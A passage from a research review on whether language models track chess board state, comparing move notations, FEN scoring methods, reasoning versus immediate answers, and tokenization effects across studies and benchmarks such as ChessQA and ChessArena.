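| Real, long | 53.0 | 51.9 | 98.1 | 97.6 |
| Synthetic, short | 31.3 | 24.9 | 94.2 | 92.3 |
| Synthetic, medium | 39.9 | 37.7 | 94.6 | 88.9 |
| Synthetic, long | 45.8 | 42.2 | 92.8 | 85.1 |

The two general-purpose models did better on longer games, although longer games are harder to track. One likely reason is that a longer prompt contains more examples of UCI moves, so a model can learn the format from them. Pieces also tend to have more legal squares later in a game, which makes a lucky guess more likely. Neither reason involves tracking the board, so the low scores on short games probably reflect unfamiliarity with the task more than failure to track the pieces.

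ChessGPT-Base made almost four times as many errors on long synthetic games as on long real ones (7.2% against 1.9%). Its gain over RedPajama does not show whether the extra training taught it the notation, the rules, a way of tracking pieces or all of these.

### Writing out the board from UCI and from PGN

Feng and colleagues also had the models convert the moves of real games into FEN, the one-line description of a position. They gave each model the moves in UCI or in PGN, which names the moving piece. They scored each answer by *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the correct string, and converted this to a similarity between 0% and 100%. The table lists the UCI score before the slash and the PGN score after it.

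| Real games | LLaMA-7B | RedPajama | ChessGPT-Base | ChessGPT-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.2 / 6.0 | 5.2 / 2.8 | 95.1 / 96.7 | 95.7 / 95.8 |
| Medium | 2.3 / 5.6 | 4.0 / 3.4 | 89.9 / 94.8 | 88.6 / 93.6 |
| Long | 1.8 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 8.9 | 85.7 / 95.4 | 81.4 / 82.7 |

For ChessGPT-Base, PGN's advantage over UCI grows from 1.6 points on short games to 9.7 on long ones. The theory of the two notations predicts this, because a UCI reader must trace longer chains of moves in longer games.

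Familiarity with PGN could also explain the result. ChessGPT's training data included about 21 million complete games in PGN, while the UCI-to-FEN examples came from a synthetic set of 1.9 million items that also covered other tasks, including PGN-to-FEN conversion. ChessGPT-Chat's result fits both explanations less well, because its PGN advantage on long games was only 1.3 points.

LLaMA and RedPajama scored below 10%, almost certainly because they were not writing FEN at all. Their scores therefore don't show what they had tracked, although Feng and colleagues take them as a sign that the models could not track the whole board. A model that ignored the moves and always wrote the starting position would score far higher. In the running example, at most 22 single-character changes turn the FEN of the starting position into the correct 66-character string, so this answer would score at least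 67% if the similarity is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string.

A model can score highly and still get the position wrong, since 95% similarity on a 60-character string allows about three wrong characters, enough to misplace a piece. The wording of the request also matters. ChessGPT-Base scored about 95% on converting PGN to FEN in the benchmark, but it failed to give coherent answers when Feng and colleagues asked it to do the same conversion in informal tests.

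### Scoring a predicted position by its legal moves

Harang and colleagues also have a model write out the position as FEN, but they compare it with the true position by the legal moves each allows. Their method needs only the model's text and a program that implements the rules of chess. The program plays m random legal moves from the predicted position and checks whether the same sequence is legal from the true position. *Precision* is the share of sequences that pass. *Recall* is the same measure with the two positions swapped.

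The next table shows both measures for four possible mistakes in the running example, with m = 1. White is to move and has 36 legal moves.

| Mistake in the predicted position | Squares correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's pawn is on h7 instead of h6 | 62 of 64 | 36/36 | 36/36 |
| White's pawn on g2 is missing | 63 of 64 | 34/36 | 34/36 |
| Black's bishop is on b4 instead of f8 | 62 of 64 | 7/7 | 7/36 |
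| It is Black's turn instead of White's | 64 of 64 | 0 | 0/36 |

Comparing squares counts the misplaced pawn and the misplaced bishop as equal errors. The pawn doesn't change White's legal moves, but the bishop on b4 gives check and leaves White only seven. All seven are also legal on the true board, so the error lowers recall but not precision. If the model gets only the side to move wrong, every square is still correct, but none of the legal moves are. Harang and colleagues give the example of a missing king, which leaves over 98% of squares correct in a position that makes no sense in chess.

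Longer sequences can reveal the pawn mistake, because Black's replies on the predicted board would include h7h6 or h7h5, which are both illegal on the true board. Harang and colleagues used m = 4. They took 10,000 games from Lichess, cut them to lengths between 5 and 50 moves, and asked GPT-4o to convert each one from PGN to FEN. Average precision fell from about 0.6 on the shortest games to 0.015 on the longest.

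These scores make board tracking look worse than it is, because one illegal move fails the whole sequence. If each move in a sequence had the same chance p of being legal, the four-move score would be p⁴. A score of 0.6 would then correspond to an 88% chance per move, and a score of 0.015 to 35%. Harang and colleagues write that the probability of a legal next move stayed near one, which is hard to reconcile with 35%.

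Over all games, their scores and edit distance ranked the predicted positions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation). The correlation fell close to zero as games got longer and the predictions got worse, so the choice of measure matters most for the games that are hardest to track.

A stricter test accepts only a perfect answer. According to Wen and colleagues, Aidan Cooper's 2025 benchmark PGN2FEN tests whether a model can turn a sequence of SAN moves into the exact FEN. They add that it exposed failures to reconstruct the board over long games. Exact matching scores all four mistakes in the table as zero, so it shows how often a model is completely right but not how wrong its other answers are.

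All of these scores depend on how well the model writes FEN. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may track the state and still fail to write it out, and that rewording the prompt can substantially change the result.

### Answers before and after written reasoning

In prompt readout, the model has to answer with its next token. Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and can use that reasoning to track the board move by move. A correct answer then shows that the model can work out the position, but not that it already represented the position before it started reasoning.

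ChessQA, a benchmark by Wen and colleagues, includes three state-tracking tasks with 100 questions each. The model receives a FEN from a real game and a sequence of UCI moves, and must give the exact resulting FEN. The sequences have 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 moves, depending on the task. These tasks are easier than tracking a whole game because the starting FEN shows where every piece is.

In October 2025, GPT-5 with its thinking mode on scored 97% across the eleven tasks on basic rules and positions, which include the three on tracking. Even if all its errors were on tracking questions, it answered at least 87% of those correctly. On the whole benchmark, which also covers tactics and evaluation, GPT-5 scored 79.3% with thinking on and 44.0% with it off. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek V3.1 (56.4% against 39.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (51.8% against 41.7%).

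Turning thinking off shortened the models' written work but did not remove it, so the lower figures are not scores for immediate answers. The prompts for every model include an instruction to analyze the question step by step, and GPT-5 wrote more than 1,200 tokens per question on average even with thinking off.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, separate the conditions more clearly. They asked models for moves in 1,000 positions, using several modes. In one mode the model receives the current board as FEN and must answer immediately, and in others it can reason first. In "blindfold" mode it receives only the moves, as a conversation averaging 47 turns, and reasons before answering. The table shows the percentage of answers that were legal when the prompt did not list the legal moves. The last four models are reasoning models, which Liu and colleagues did not test on immediate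 answers.

| Model | Board given, immediate answer | Board given, reasoning allowed | Moves only, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.2 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 64.2 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.5 | 44.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | – | 90.7 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 85.5 | 68.7 |
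| o3 | – | 98.0 | 86.9 |

All four reasoning models did much worse without the board. Liu and colleagues read the responses of DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao and found that both models tried to rebuild the board in writing and had trouble with long games. In a separate test with the board given, DeepSeek-R1 identified the piece on a named square every time, and over 98% of the moves it listed for that piece were legal, so an inability to apply the rules does not explain its poor results without the board. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may also have cut off some reconstructions.

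When allowed to reason, the other four models produced at least as many legal moves from the move history as from the board. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation without reconstructing the position, which they describe as closer to guessing. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to reconstruct the board without writing much.

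A legal-move rate above 70% is too high for blind guessing, but it is weak evidence that the model tracks the whole board. The model can move any piece, so it can avoid those whose positions it doesn't track, whereas a prompt ending in f1 requires a move by the piece on that square. None of the modes combines a move history with an immediate answer, which would come closest to prompt readout.

*LLM Chess* (2025) found a similarly clear gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models in full games. No model in ChessArena had beaten an engine rated at about 1600 on Lichess, but later models play much better. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in October 2026, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. These ratings measure playing strength, and a model can play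 well without tracking the board if it receives the current position with each question.

### How the format can cause a failure

Toshniwal and colleagues gave each square its own token. A general-purpose model uses a vocabulary built for ordinary text, which may split b5 into "b" and "5". The probability of the answer is then a product,

p(b5 | prompt) = p("b" | prompt) · p("5" | prompt, "b"),

and a researcher who looks only at the next token sees a column letter, not a square. The query can also break in an unusual place. If the vocabulary normally splits f1b5 into "f", "1b" and "5", a prompt that stops after f1 ends with the token "1", which the model has rarely encountered there.

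Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained two pretrained models, Llama and Pythia, to choose moves from FEN strings. Training failed with the models' usual vocabularies, which merge neighboring piece letters, such as "pk" for a pawn and a king, into one token. Training succeeded after they switched to one token per character and wrote out runs of empty squares in full, and Llama then made legal moves 99.91% of the time. They made both changes together, so the new tokens may not account for all of the improvement. Bhaskar and colleagues added a separate token for each of the 64 squares to their own model because its original vocabulary split square names inconsistently.

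UCI may also be rare in a model's training text, because people usually publish games in SAN. Wen and colleagues argue that current models have almost certainly encountered FEN, PGN and UCI in training, since all three are common online, but a model can encounter a notation without seeing enough examples to use it well.

Chat models add a third problem. The service puts special markers around the prompt, including one after it that opens the model's reply. If the prompt ends in f1, this marker comes between f1 and the prediction, so the next token begins a reply instead of completing a move.

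Several experiments show that models answer differently when the same position or game is written differently:

- Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 500 positions, each once as FEN and once as an English list of the same facts, and asked how far ahead White was. The two answers were within three pawns of each other in 97.4% of cases for GPT-5.1, but in only 54.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They asked each question once, so some of the difference may be random variation between calls.
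- Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces to ChessQA prompts that already contained the FEN. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%.
- Feng and colleagues asked ChessGPT-Base which side was ahead in a game. Adding an opening brace, the character that begins a comment in PGN, raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 53.7%.

Hu and colleagues also rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees, which keeps them legal but puts the pieces in unusual places. The six models often refused to evaluate the rotated boards, in 818 answers because they said one side had more than one king. Every board had exactly one king of each color. Here the whole position was in the prompt, so the models had misread the FEN.

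Models sometimes give illegal moves even when they could avoid them without tracking the board. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, listed every legal move in the prompt and asked models to choose one. The share of illegal answers was 0.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and 9.0% for Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor. Lesort and colleagues attribute some of these to bad formatting. Without a baseline like this, a researcher testing whether a model tracks the board could mistake similar errors for a failure to remember where the pieces are.

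Familiarity with a format can also inflate a model's score. A model that has learned from many games in PGN can continue one plausibly by recapturing or developing a piece, even if it tracks the position only roughly. If it then fails in UCI, the UCI score may be too low, the PGN score too high, or both.

### Separating a missing state from an unfamiliar format

*Sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board state* reports an early informal test of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The author gave the chatbot 25 moves by White and 24 by Black from an unpublished game and asked for the FEN, then asked for a list of the pieces in a separate chat. The FEN omitted Black's queen, but the list placed it correctly on d8. The list omitted Black's pawns on f7, g7 and h7, but the FEN included all three. The chatbot could therefore recover the positions of all four pieces from the moves, but a researcher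 who used only one format would have concluded that it had lost track of some of them.

Both answers also put a black rook on a8, but that rook had moved to a2, where White captured it. A mistake that appears in two formats is more likely to come from the model's tracking of the game than from either format. This was a single game, and the author found that even telling the chatbot to use a chess engine it could not access improved its FEN.

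A controlled version would keep the game and the question fixed and change one thing at a time. In the running example, the question could be where the piece on f1 can go, and the researcher could give the game in four ways:

| How the prompt gives the game | Example | Change from plain UCI |
|---|---|---|
| UCI | `g1f3` | None |
| UCI in words | "from g1 to f3" | Wording only |
| UCI with piece letters | `Ng1f3` | The moving piece is named |
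| UCI and a list of pieces | `g1f3`, then "White: king e1, …" | The board is given |

The version in words contains the same information as UCI, so if a model fails with UCI but succeeds with the words, the notation caused the failure. Comparing UCI with SAN cannot show this, because the two also differ in the information they contain.

Giving the model a list of the pieces tests whether it can answer this kind of question at all. If it succeeds with the list but fails with all three versions that give only moves, it probably did not have the position available when it answered. If it fails even with the list, it could be having trouble with the rules, the answer format or reading the list, so the test cannot show whether it tracked the game.

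The researcher should put a few solved examples from other games in every prompt to teach the model the answer format, and require a single square with no written reasoning. If the service provides probabilities, the researcher can score all 64 squares by multiplying the probabilities of each square's tokens, which makes it possible to compute R-precision again. If it returns only text, the researcher can repeat each prompt to see how much the answers vary by chance. Extra training on UCI would also make the format familiar, but as with RAP, it could teach the model to track the board.
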